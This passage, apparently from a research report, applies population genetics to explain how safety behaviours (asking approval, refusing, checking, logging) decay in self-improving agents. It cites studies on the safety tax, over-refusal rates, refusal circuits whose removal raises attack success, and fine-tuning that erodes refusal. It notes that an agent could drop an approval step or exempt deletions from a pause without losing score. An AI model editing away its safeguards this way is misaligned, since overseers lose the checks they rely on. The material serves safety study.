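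Drift makes small populations uniform. In the textbook's model, adapted to N agents that each have one copy of their code, the chance that two randomly chosen agents differ falls by a fraction 1/N per generation if no new changes arise. After 50 generations, that chance is 8% of its original value in a population of 20 and 95% in a population of 1,000.

If asking puts an agent at no disadvantage and m = 0.01, the expected share of agents that still ask after 50 generations is 61%, whatever the population size. In a large population, the share would be close to 61% in any single run. In a small one, it is more likely to end up near 100% or near 0%, and 61% is the average over many separate runs. A single run with a small population in which every agent still asks is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is durable.

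Drift also explains why neutral mutations take over, in the long run, at the rate at which they arise in a single genome, whatever the size of the population. With m = 0.01, a population of ten agents produces a newly broken version about once every ten generations, while a population of 1,000 produces about ten in every generation. But if asking doesn't affect success, every agent has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole future population. That chance is one in ten in the small population and one in 1,000 in the large one. The rate at which broken versions arise and go on to take over is

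$$Nm\times\frac{1}{N}=m$$

In the lecture notes *Molecular Evolution*, Andrew Kern calls this result amazing and, at first, counterintuitive. It is easier to understand by following a single line of descent. Each copy in the line has a chance m of breaking the behaviour, regardless of how many other agents are alive at the time.

One can also follow a line of descent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, where a new version never fully replaces the others. If a behaviour has no effect on selection and edits never restore it, its chance of surviving t edits is (1 − m)^t, where m is the chance that a single edit removes it.

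Hitchhiking can also make a behaviour disappear from a population within a few generations, even if nearly all agents had it, because one helpful edit can spread an agent's entire code, including any faults. If breakages and improvements occur independently, hitchhiking doesn't raise the average rate of neutral loss, because the helpful edit could just as easily have arisen in an agent that still asks.

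### Costs and benefits too small for selection

Drift also limits how small an effect selection can act on. Lynch puts this limit at roughly 1/Nₑ, and selection barely acts on effects much smaller than that. Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals, partly because some never reproduce.

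In a population with an effective size of 20, the limit is 5%, so a 3% disadvantage from asking falls a little below it. A standard formula from population genetics gives a newly broken version about an 8% chance of taking over, compared with 5% if asking carried no disadvantage. In an idealised population of 1,000, its chance is about 6%, compared with 0.1%. The same disadvantage therefore multiplies the broken version's chances by less than two in the smaller population and by about sixty in the larger one.

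A small population should therefore lose a slightly disadvantageous behaviour at close to the slower, neutral rate. But selection in such a population can't act on small benefits either. If a designer gave agents a 3% advantage for asking, a population of 20 would often lose the habit anyway.

Breeding experiments with one or two individuals per generation are an extreme case, because selection can neither promote nor remove mutations with effects below about 25%. The Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive came close to this, because it had a population of one. A working child became the next parent whatever its score, so a safety behaviour that lowered the score was not selected against, and was lost only if a change broke it.

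Noisy benchmarks have a similar effect. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's parent-selection formula, an agent that solves half its tasks loses 3% of its selection weight if its score falls by 0.6 of a percentage point. But if the score is based on 60 tasks, each an independent trial, chance typically moves it by about 6.5 points (the standard error), more than ten times the 0.6-point effect of asking.

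Despite this noise, agents that ask would still do slightly worse than the others over many thousands of comparisons. In a run of 80 iterations, though, luck could easily reverse the result. Luck could also outweigh the effect of a safety item added to the benchmark, because one task in a set of 60 is worth about 1.7 points, which is well within the noise of a single evaluation.

### Time until the behaviour is gone

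In *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, Masel, King and Maughan (2007) calculated how long a whole population takes to lose adaptive plasticity, the ability to respond to a change in conditions, when it goes unused. Asking before deleting is similar, because an agent asks only when it is about to delete something.

In their model, the population has a constant size N, mutations break the trait at rate m, and individuals without it have a selective advantage. For small values, that advantage is the same as the cost c used here. They also modelled conditions that return from time to time and kill every individual without the trait, which bears on how often a behaviour must be used to survive. If the conditions never return, the main term in the expected time to loss is

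$$\frac{1}{m+c/2}$$

With a breakage rate of m = 0.001 and no cost, this comes to 1,000 generations. At the same breakage rate, a cost of 2% (c = 0.02), which few benchmarks could detect, shortens it to about 91.

Under this formula, once c is much larger than 2m, a developer gains more by reducing the behaviour's disadvantage than by making edits safer. If the behaviour carries no disadvantage, halving m to 0.0005 through more careful edits doubles the time from 1,000 generations to 2,000. If the disadvantage is 2%, the same change raises the time only from 91 generations to 95.

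Population size has little effect on how long the loss takes. Masel and colleagues found that the time to loss depends on population size only through its logarithm, which doubles when a population grows from 100 to 10,000. A related result from Lynch helps explain both the logarithm and the halving of c. A mutation with advantage c takes about (2/c) ln N generations to spread through a population of N single-copy organisms, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since 2/c is 1 divided by c/2, this matches the term above when breakage is very rare. The spread takes time even when selection favours it, because a single broken version has to multiply until its descendants replace all the others.

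The figures of 1,000 and 91 generations are only leading terms, useful for comparing cases but too short as forecasts. In the recursion, which leaves out drift, the share of agents that ask falls to 1% after about 4,600 generations if asking carries no disadvantage and after about 360 if it carries the 2% disadvantage. With m = 0.001 and no disadvantage, 92% of lineages would still have the behaviour after 80 edits, so an experiment that short could easily find no decay.

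### The missing measurements

Nobody seems to have measured m or c for a safety behaviour in a self-improving agent. All the values above are assumptions, and plausible values give very different results. With no cost, for example, the leading term is 10 generations if m is 0.1 and 10,000 if m is 0.0001.

To measure m, a researcher could start with an agent that asks before deleting, let it edit itself once, and repeat this many times from the same starting point. The researcher would keep every child that still runs, whatever its score, and check whether it asks. If all 300 children asked, m would probably be below 1%. Showing that m was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 children, all of which asked. The result would apply only to that agent and that way of editing it, and m might change as later generations moved the approval step to another part of the code.

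A small c is harder to measure. The researcher would compare two versions of an agent that differed only in whether they asked. Each version would need roughly 110,000 independent attempts at a task to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points in a score near 50%, but only about 1,600 for a difference of five points. Running both versions on the same tasks should reduce these numbers, but a c large enough to matter over 100 generations could still be too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect.

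Biologists can sometimes estimate the burden of a trait without comparing offspring. Karakoç and colleagues reached their figure for bacterial spores by counting molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. Making one spore takes about 2.4 billion of them, and reviving it takes another 6.8 billion. Most of the burden of making the spore comes from diverting materials that the cell could have used to grow. A developer could similarly add up the time and computation that an agent uses for asking, but would still have to work out how much these lower its chance of becoming a parent.

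## What a safety behaviour costs an agent

Even a 2% disadvantage can cut a behaviour's expected survival time to about a tenth, so it matters where such disadvantages come from. A behaviour that loses its reward is under reversed rather than relaxed selection if it also carries a disadvantage.

Lahti and colleagues divide the costs of a trait into two kinds. An organism incurs constitutive costs in every environment, simply by having or using the trait, and contingent costs only in environments with some particular feature.

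### Mosquitoes and sticklebacks

Some *Culex* mosquitoes resist insecticide by making an altered form of acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme their nervous system needs. The insecticide can't disable the altered form, but that form does the enzyme's normal job less well. Resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller, survive the winter less often and get eaten more. These disadvantages are constitutive, meaning they are present whether or not anyone is spraying. Surviving the insecticide more than makes up for them where people spray, but resistance is only a disadvantage once the spraying stops.

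The threespine stickleback, a small fish that has colonised many lakes from the sea, has bony plates along its sides that protect it from predators. Young fish grow more slowly while building plates in fresh water, but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water has too little of the dissolved minerals needed to build them. Lakes also have fewer predatory fish. Moving to fresh water therefore made armour less useful and gave it a drawback that it doesn't have in salt water.

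Asking for approval likewise puts an agent at a disadvantage in settings where nobody is there to reply. The burden that the habit carries in every setting is much smaller. If the habit depends on a line in the agent's prompt, the model has to process that line on every task, including tasks with nothing to delete.

### How a cost can fall while the trait stays

A later change can offset the harm a trait does without removing the trait. Lahti and colleagues expect older traits to do less harm because compensating mutations have had more time to arise. In one New England population of potato beetles, one of several harmful effects of insecticide resistance weakened between 1999 and 2005, apparently through genetic changes. In some populations of malaria parasites, compensating mutations may have reduced the harm of chloroquine resistance so much that the resistance will persist after doctors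 stop using the drug. The streptomycin resistance in Lenski's bacteria had a similar history.

While people are still spraying, a resistant beetle can't gain by losing its resistance, so selection can only reduce the drawbacks of being resistant. After the spraying stops, a mutation that removes resistance also removes all of its drawbacks, and will usually beat one that removes only some of them. An agent that asks before deleting files might keep that behaviour but reduce its drawbacks by asking once per batch instead of once per file. A developer would do better to make that change before the self-improvement run begins, because during the run it has to compete with edits that remove the question altogether.

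### Yeast that lost its brakes

*Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* (Kvitek and Sherlock, 2013) provides the clearest case of selection removing safeguards. Three yeast populations had evolved for 448 generations in chemostats, vessels with a steady inflow of fresh medium. Glucose was scarce, but the supply never varied. Kvitek and Sherlock sequenced whole populations about every 70 generations, which let them detect mutations carried by as few as 1% of cells, and found 117 mutations.

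Yeast cells have signalling networks that detect food and stress and adjust growth to match. Of the mutations in genes that mutated repeatedly, 53% were in three of these networks. Most of the mutations (73%) were of kinds likely to disrupt a protein's function. The gene *MTH1* mutated 19 separate times, and losing it leaves the cell's glucose transporters permanently switched on. Other mutations broke genes that restrain growth, or a gene that helps the cell enter a resting state. The yeast also lost parts of another network, which briefly halts growth when the surroundings become too salty.

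These sensing and braking networks had become a handicap because the food never ran out. A cell that paused or held back divided less often than one that didn't. The handicap seems to have come mainly from what the networks did, and less from the energy needed to build them. Holding back is therefore a disadvantage only where food keeps arriving.

Kvitek and Sherlock then starved 18 of the evolved clones, and all 18 died faster than the ancestor. Most clones carried several mutations, so the researchers also tested nine strains with one mutation each, and four of these died significantly faster. Earlier work had shown that three of those four mutations were beneficial on their own in the chemostat, so these three helped in steady conditions but were harmful in starvation. The other five mutations did no significant harm in this test, though starvation is only one of the dangers the networks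 respond to.

An approval step is a brake in much the same sense, and a benchmark that never presents a real danger is a constant environment. But these populations contained around a billion cells, so selection could remove brakes with disadvantages far too small to affect selection in an archive of a few dozen agents.

### What refusing, asking, checking and logging cost

A safety behaviour's disadvantages affect selection only if they change what the selection rule measures. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, extra time matters only if the agent hits a time limit, and extra tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes, which developers usually pay for) matter only if they lower the score.

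| Behaviour | Task score | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Falls if the agent refuses harmless tasks that look dangerous | Usually saves time, because the agent stops early | Usually saves tokens |
| Asking for approval | Falls if nobody answers | The wait for a reply | The question and the reply |
| Checking | Falls if the check blocks a valid action, rises if it catches a mistake | Extra steps | The check and its output |
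| Logging | Probably unchanged | Very little | The entry, if the model writes it; none if ordinary code does |

The best measurements of checking come from agents that write tests for their own code. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to encourage or discourage four models from writing new test files, and compared each model with its normal behaviour on the same 500 programming tasks. The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13 per model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For three of the models, however, the number of model calls or tokens changed substantially. Writing tests would therefore be close to neutral in a system that selects only for solved tasks, but could be a disadvantage in one that also selects for using fewer calls or tokens.

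A non-significant drop in score could still matter over many generations. Thirteen tasks out of 500 is 2.6 percentage points. If an agent's score fell from 70% to 67.4%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would reduce its selection weight by about 3%.

Some systems do select for lower cost. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) describes a controller that learns which steps of a multi-agent workflow to leave out. Of the steps it predicts it can safely skip, it chooses the one that saves the most. On a set of Python problems, it first tries to skip the verifier, but the verifier runs if a guard based on executing the code blocks the skip. The guard is there because nothing would otherwise stop a controller that only minimised cost from dropping the verifier.

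An agent can also lose marks for stopping. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, addresses a weakness in tests that inspect only the final answer. An agent that safely halts after a fault may fail such a test, while one that blindly repeats an action may pass, even if repeating it charged an account twice.

### The safety tax on reasoning

Training a model to refuse can make it worse at other things, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. The tax is the drop in the model's average score on ordinary reasoning tasks from before safety training to after, or zero if the score went up.

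In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning accuracy a model loses when it is trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusals. With short, blunt refusals, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. With refusals that included long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but harmful answers fell only to 30.8%. The trade-off varied a good deal between models. On the science questions, training on the long refusals lowered one model's accuracy by one percentage point, and lowered another's by eight points without making it any safer.

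Much of the accuracy lost in safety training came from how the examples were written. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that training a model on text unlike its own harms its performance. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, reword the safety examples before being trained on them. Training on the original blunt refusals reduced its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the reworded ones reduced it to 48.7%. The safety score rose from 38.3% before any safety training to 99.5% with the originals and 96.3% with the reworded examples. The rewording was a deliberate compensating change that recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy with a small loss of safety.

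Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, removed nearly all of the tax, at least on average. They trained models on safety and reasoning together and corrected each step of the training. Let g_s be the gradient for safety, which gives the direction of the weight change that training for safety calls for, and g_r the gradient for reasoning. The corrected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

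The product g_s · g_r is negative when a step towards safety would undo progress in reasoning. The formula then subtracts only the conflicting part of the safety gradient, and otherwise leaves the gradient unchanged. For sufficiently small steps, this prevents the safety update from lowering the reasoning score.

The average score over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 73.35 to 73.84 for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 65.50 to 64.82 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Neither change means much, since one more correct answer on the smallest test, a 30-question mathematics competition, moves the average by 0.67. The models also got extra practice in reasoning, which may have hidden some of the safety behaviour's effect on their scores. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73, which would matter if agents were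 selected as parents by their scores on that test.

Safety training had a clearer drawback when Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. The model wrongly refused 22.33% of them, compared with 4.67% before safety training. When the safety training left out examples meant to prevent such refusals, the figure was 47.67%. This habit would lower an agent's score only on a benchmark where some tasks look dangerous.

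*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training. Newer results make the claim of inevitability hard to defend. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic examples to a model's initial training data, also reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It notes that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods with a low tax. If so, developers are already selecting for safety behaviours that reduce capabilities little, before self-improvement begins.

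### Does evolution remove the cost?

Lin and colleagues take the pessimistic view that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". They argue that if a safety filter slows an agent down or rejects some high-scoring outputs, removing it raises the score, and selection then spreads the version without the filter. In their view, optimisation itself does this whenever the selection rule doesn't explicitly reward safety, and they cite the safety tax as evidence.

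The argument about filters is sound when the delay or the rejected outputs affect selection. The safety tax is weaker evidence of a selective disadvantage. Selection requires differences between agents, and in a system with frozen weights, every agent has the same model and therefore the same loss of reasoning ability. Deleting an approval step from the scaffold doesn't restore any of it. The tax becomes a disadvantage c only in systems that retrain the model, and only if a version can regain reasoning ability by losing its refusals. That is plausible because, in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the earlier reasoning training had raised the model's share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. But the gains from rewording the examples show that a model can also recover much of its reasoning ability while still refusing.

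Lin and colleagues' claim also assumes that safety behaviours put an agent at a disadvantage, but some don't lower its score. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined agents doing simulated customer service, where a written policy requires certain look-ups before an agent changes a record. Even in runs that passed, a standard agent had skipped a required look-up before 25.4% of its changes in the airline setting and 47.6% in the retail setting. The benchmark gave those runs full marks whether or not the agent had checked, so a habit of checking would be under relaxed selection.

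The claim fails outright where caution raises the score. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied airline tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which some tools will carry out a change even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the agent had left the database in the wrong state without any sign of trouble. Checking each change before making it could prevent some of these failures and so raise the agent's score. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) applies the same idea to shell commands, with a gate that refuses badly formed commands before they take effect.

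A badly designed safety check can lower an agent's score where a good one would raise it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that checks whether an agent's actions follow the policy. In one task, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the action because the reply wasn't literally "yes". The agent passed that task in all four trials without the verifier and in one of four with it. Selection would favour removing this verifier if such errors were common, but it would favour a less literal version even more if the verifier also caught real mistakes.

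### Costly, neutral or useful

The paired comparison that would measure c, between two copies of an agent that differ in one behaviour, can also classify that behaviour. Let R be the share of tasks that the agent passes only with the behaviour (the tasks it rescues), and S the share that the agent passes only without it (the tasks it spoils). The behaviour changes the score by

$$\Delta=R-S$$

The selection rule converts this change into a difference in the number of offspring. If the magnitude of that difference is below the drift limit of about 1/Nₑ, the behaviour is effectively neutral. If it is larger, selection favours the behaviour when Δ is positive and acts against it when Δ is negative. If the rule also counts time or tokens, the developer has to include them in the score.

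The examples below use the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula and an agent that would solve half its tasks if it lacked the safety behaviour. The shares of tasks are invented unless a source is named.

Refusing to write malware is neutral on a benchmark of ordinary bugs, where R and S are both zero. Suppose instead that one task in ten looks dangerous but is harmless, that the agent refuses an extra 17.7% of those, the increase that Sun and colleagues found, and that it would have solved half of the tasks it refuses. S is then about 0.9 points, and the agent's selection weight falls by about 4%. The behaviour is still effectively neutral in a population with an effective size of 20, where the limit is 5%, but it is selected against in one of 1,000, where the limit is 0.1%.

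**Asking before deleting files.** Suppose one task in ten involves a deletion and nobody is there to answer the agent. It fails all of those tasks, including the half it would have solved, so S is 5 points and R is zero. As before, a five-point drop cuts the agent's weight by 24%, enough for selection to act against the habit even in a small population. If the benchmark included a simulated user who replied promptly, S would be close to zero and the habit would be neutral.

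**Checking the policy before changing a record.** If the agent fails half its tasks and 78% of those failures are silent database errors, as on the airline tasks, then 39% of all tasks fail this way. A check that turned one in ten of these failures into a pass would give an R of 3.9 points. If it also blocked valid actions in 2% of the tasks that the agent would have passed, S would be 1 point. The agent's weight would rise by about 14%, so selection would help to keep the check. But if the check blocked valid actions in 10% of those tasks, S would be 5 points, the weight would fall by about 5%, and selection would favour agents without it. Making the check accept any clear "yes" could reverse this while still catching the same mistakes.

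## Why some unused behaviours persist

California ground squirrels kick sand at rattlesnakes. Some populations have lived without rattlesnakes for between 70,000 and 300,000 years, but they still recognise snakes and kick sand at them. Once selection stops maintaining a behaviour, the behaviour should decay at least as fast as mutations break it. Either mutations very rarely break this one, or something else is maintaining it. Whatever the cause, it might also protect an agent's safety behaviours.

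### Behaviour that outlasts anatomy

The squirrels lost their venom resistance faster than their behaviour towards snakes. Squirrels near Sunol, which have long lived among rattlesnakes, resist the venom well, according to the Ecology Center's *The Best of Enemies*. Squirrels from Davis, whose lineage had spent 9,000 years without rattlesnakes, resist it less, and squirrels whose ancestors colonised snake-free islands about 60,000 years ago resist it less still. Squirrels around Lake Tahoe and Mount Shasta have little or no resistance. Yet the Ecology Center reports that in the laboratory they treated a snake much as the Sunol squirrels did, which could endanger them if rattlesnakes ever moved in.

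The behaviour does not last forever. Arctic ground squirrels, whose lineage has lived without snakes for about three million years, appear to have lost both their resistance to venom and their ability to recognise snakes.

*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) describes a similar mismatch in village weavers, African birds that throw out the eggs cuckoos lay in their nests. People took some weavers to Hispaniola, where there were no cuckoos, and the weavers there kept rejecting foreign eggs for at least 100 to 200 years. But their own eggs lost the distinctive markings that make a foreign egg easy to spot, so the surviving behaviour no longer works as well.

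Like the weavers, an agent might keep asking for approval after an edit has made the scaffold answer "yes" automatically. A test that only counted its requests would not detect the problem.

A behaviour may outlast the anatomy that made it effective partly because losing the anatomy first can weaken selection against the behaviour. On several Hawaiian islands, a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song, and mutations that silence the wings have spread. The silent males still make the singing movements, with no measurable reduction after about 50 generations. Once the wings were silent, the movements no longer attracted flies, so selection against the movements became much weaker, although they still use energy.

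It is unclear how general the pattern is. Rayner and colleagues caution that it "has not been subject to quantitative analysis", and they also list defences that disappeared quickly. A partly decayed behaviour is harder to notice than a shrunken bone, because the animal may still perform it perfectly but less often. Biologists are probably also more likely to write about squirrels that still fear snakes where there are none than about squirrels that have lost the fear.

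An agent's code changes far more per generation than a squirrel's genes do, so the time spans don't carry over to software either, and the reasons a behaviour persists are more useful than how long it lasts.

### Shared parts

The crickets' singing movements come from a network of neurons that also serves other behaviours. A mutation that stopped the movements by damaging this network would probably damage those behaviours too, so selection would remove it. Biologists call it buttressing pleiotropy when a trait persists because it shares parts with something selection still maintains. Ostrowski's digital organisms kept the OR function for the same reason.

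An unused defence can also persist because it shares parts with one still in use. Blumstein's (2006) multipredator hypothesis predicts that one remaining predator may be enough to maintain defences against predators that have gone. Most prey have several predators, and defences against them may work together or depend on linked genes. For example, a squirrel that must still watch for hawks might stay generally vigilant, and so remain wary of snakes after the snakes have gone.

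The hypothesis depends on the explicit assumption that the defences do not evolve independently (Blumstein, 2009). Even then, a defence that reduces the animal's fitness when used should disappear quickly once the predator has gone. For example, male guppies lose their camouflage colouring soon after predators disappear, because females prefer bright males.

For an agent, the hypothesis suggests building one general safeguard instead of many specific ones. For example, a single function might pause before any action the agent can't undo, such as deleting a file, changing a customer's record or making a payment. If the benchmark penalises wrong changes to records, and the pause prevents some of them, selection will maintain the function, so the agent will also keep pausing before deletions even if the benchmark has no deletion tasks. If each action had its own function, selection would maintain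 only the one for records.

The protection lasts only as long as the parts stay shared. A self-improving agent could add one line that exempts deletions from the pause. The exemption wouldn't affect how the agent handles records, so its benchmark score would stay the same, or rise if the pause had been wasting time.

### Behaviours that appear only when needed

An animal carries its armour everywhere, but it performs most behaviours only when something triggers them. A squirrel that never meets a snake, for example, spends no time kicking sand at one. Rayner and colleagues think this is a major reason why unused behaviours persist. Biologists call such traits plastic, and this report calls them conditional behaviours.

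The formula for the time until a behaviour disappears, 1/(m + c/2), shows how much this can help. If the breakage rate m is 0.001 and asking for approval on every task would lower an agent's reproductive success by 5%, the formula gives about 38 generations. If the agent needs to ask on only one task in 100, the average disadvantage c falls to 0.05% and the time rises to 800 generations. As before, these figures are for comparison.

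The time still can't exceed 1/m, which is 1,000 generations here, however rarely the agent asks for approval. When a behaviour is expressed only in certain situations, selection can't act on its disadvantage, or on damage to it, outside those situations. An agent whose approval step no longer works behaves the same as its siblings until it is about to delete something. Finding how often that situation must arise for selection to act on the damage requires a separate calculation.

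Conditional behaviours can also disappear quickly. Rayner and colleagues describe an experiment on water fleas revived from dormant eggs in lake sediment. Some water fleas change how they respond to light when they detect chemicals from fish. Six of ten clones from a period when fish were common did this, compared with one of ten from about ten years after that period. The samples are small, and maintaining the chemical sense may have reduced survival or reproduction, in which case selection would have acted against it even when no fish were around.

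Bladon, Pascoal and colleagues (2023), in *The evolutionary demise of a social interaction*, watched a similar loss as it happened. Burying beetles raise their larvae on a dead mouse and feed them after they hatch. The researchers removed the parents before hatching in every generation of two laboratory populations, so no parent fed its larvae or needed to. At a few points they let the parents stay and compared them with beetles from populations that had cared for their young throughout.

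After 42 generations, fathers from the populations without care left the nest significantly sooner than fathers from the others, while mothers stayed about as long. After 47 generations, larvae from the populations without care begged less. These changes were probably too fast to come from random mutation. Bladon and colleagues suggest that selection favoured alternatives to care, and larvae in these populations had evolved larger jaws and cooperated more with their siblings. The mothers' behaviour persisted, so the survival of an unused behaviour may depend on whether something more useful replaces it. Similarly, an agent whose questions are never answered might start making a backup before each deletion. It would then ask less often, but perhaps without much harm.

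### Wasps bred to learn quickly

*What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens to a new ability in a parasitic wasp when selection for it stops or becomes occasional. The wasps can learn to associate a colour with food. In the experiment, they fed for an hour on blue or yellow paper, and a day later chose between the two colours in a maze. A group's score could range from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning it had learned nothing. After ten generations of breeding from quick learners, the score had risen from 23 to 34.

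The researchers then stopped selecting in some lines of wasps and selected only once every six or seven generations in others. By generation 32, after 22 generations without selection, the lines where selection had stopped still scored 16.6 points higher than control lines that had never been selected. Lines with occasional selection scored 25.0 points higher than the controls, so the advantage in the lines without it was still about two thirds as large.

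Liefting and colleagues concluded that quick learning was slowly disappearing and therefore carried a small disadvantage. They had looked for that disadvantage directly and found no significant difference in lifespan, body size, fat, eggs or number of offspring. The conclusion isn't secure, because the three extra rounds of selection may have improved the other lines further. A direct comparison with generation 10 could have resolved this, but scores varied too much from one generation to another. The comparison between lines also used only three lines per treatment, after one line nearly died out for an unknown reason.

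On either interpretation, an ability with little or no measurable disadvantage lasted well without selection, and selecting in about one generation in seven was enough to keep it higher than with no selection. This is encouraging for safety behaviours that put agents at little disadvantage. But the wasps' learning ability probably depends on many genes with small effects, so a single mutation was unlikely to remove it, whereas a single edit to an agent can delete an approval step.

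### Does refusal share parts with competence?

Researchers have studied the mechanism of refusal more than that of any other safety behaviour. If a model refuses harmful requests using parts that it also uses for programming, retraining that damaged refusal would tend to lower its programming score, and selection would discard the retrained model. If refusal has its own small circuit, that circuit could break without affecting the score.

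Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found evidence for a small refusal circuit in three language models that had not yet had safety training but already refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. With the weights frozen, they searched each model for a small set of neurons that would refuse on its own while the remaining neurons complied. The set they found in each model contained less than 1% of the parameters. On its own it refused every harmful request in the test, and without it the model refused none. On another benchmark, removing the circuit raised the share of successful attacks from 33–48% to 88–91%, far more than removing the same number of random neurons did.

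The circuit may be less independent than this suggests. The search covered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It left the attention layers intact, which move information between tokens. A circuit that refused everything would also refuse 100% of harmful requests, so that figure alone doesn't show that the circuit can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same model, they found different refusal circuits that shared only 26% of their components on average. They take this as a sign of redundancy, which might help protect refusal, but the circuits could not have been complete backups for one another because removing one eliminated nearly all refusal. Two random sets of the same size would share only about 0.4% of their components, so the overlap may include components that every circuit needs. Yu and colleagues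 suggest that some of these serve basic language abilities. If so, selection for competence would help maintain them.

The researchers also restricted safety training to the circuit. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.44 percentage points, but training the same number of random neurons preserved these scores about equally well. Much of the preserved competence may therefore come from changing few weights, rather than from refusal being separable from competence. Training the circuit did improve safety more than training random neurons. For one model, an average of 5% of attacks succeeded after the former, compared with 20% after the latter.

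Other work also finds that refusal is concentrated in certain parts of a model, but is harder to isolate. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair of models, copying the feed-forward weights restored refusal on 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks, while copying the attention weights restored it on 5, 2 and 10. The most useful block of four layers was the same in all six of their searches. However, adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusal, and copying the feed-forward weights in the same pair also made the model refuse 11 out of 30 harmless prompts.

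Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no separation between safety and other abilities in five models. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, then trained the models further on either mathematics or harmful answers. Changes along those directions improved mathematics more than random changes of the same size did, but they also made answers more harmful. When the training data mixed mathematics with harmful answers, removing the changes along those directions reduced both harm and mathematical ability. Any training seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

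These findings are compatible. A small set of neurons can be enough for refusal and also serve other functions, and Ponkshe and colleagues tested only directions, which are combinations of many weights. A small circuit is less exposed to decay because fewer changes will hit it. But if it is also separate from the circuits used for other tasks, damage to it won't show in the benchmark score.

The ability to say "I don't know" may help to sustain refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) concludes that models share a commitment to refuse across both kinds of refusal, those for lack of knowledge and those for safety, which then takes a different form in each. A benchmark that rewarded admitting ignorance might therefore help to maintain part of the machinery for refusing harmful requests. Programming benchmarks usually give no marks for declining,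 so they could weaken it.

Recognising harm is probably the part of refusal best supported by other abilities, because a model that understands a request to rob a bank already has most of what it needs to recognise the request as harmful. But a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. With a single pass, one model kept 96% of its ability to detect harm but only 16% of its measured refusal. Refusal also fell further than the ability to do tasks, although the difference was clear in only one of three models.

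### Lost expression and lost machinery

Chickens have no teeth, but their embryos retain the early signals that start tooth formation, and researchers have used these signals to make chickens grow simple teeth. The teeth lack enamel and dentine because the genes for those materials have decayed. Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) review many such cases in *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* and argue that when a lost trait returns, some of the machinery for making it had usually survived.

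The machinery behind an unused trait can survive because it has another use. Snakes have kept many of the genes for building legs, probably because the same genes help to build genitals, and some fossil snakes with hind legs may descend from legless ancestors. The machinery can also survive because the trait is still used under some conditions. Biologists thought that most parasitic wasps had lost the ability to make fat more than 200 million years ago, but at least one species still makes it when its host contains little fat. A lineage can also recover a lost trait from relatives that kept it, much as a developer could restore a behaviour from an archived version.

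The later, more specialised steps in building a trait tend to decay before the early, shared ones, and refusal may decay in the same order. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions, mathematics problems and medical questions. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least ten percentage points higher than before. Training on general instructions usually weakened refusal, whereas training on mathematics or medicine almost never did.

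For each original model, the researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to classify requests as harmful or harmless. They then applied the probe unchanged to the retrained models. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 retrained models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

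The weakened models seem to have stopped expressing the behaviour while keeping much of the mechanism behind it, though with some damage near the output. On harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation at the end of the request fell to a median of 84%. With new probes trained on the weakened models, the separation just before the answer recovered to only 67%, so some of the information there had disappeared and the rest had only changed form. A probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

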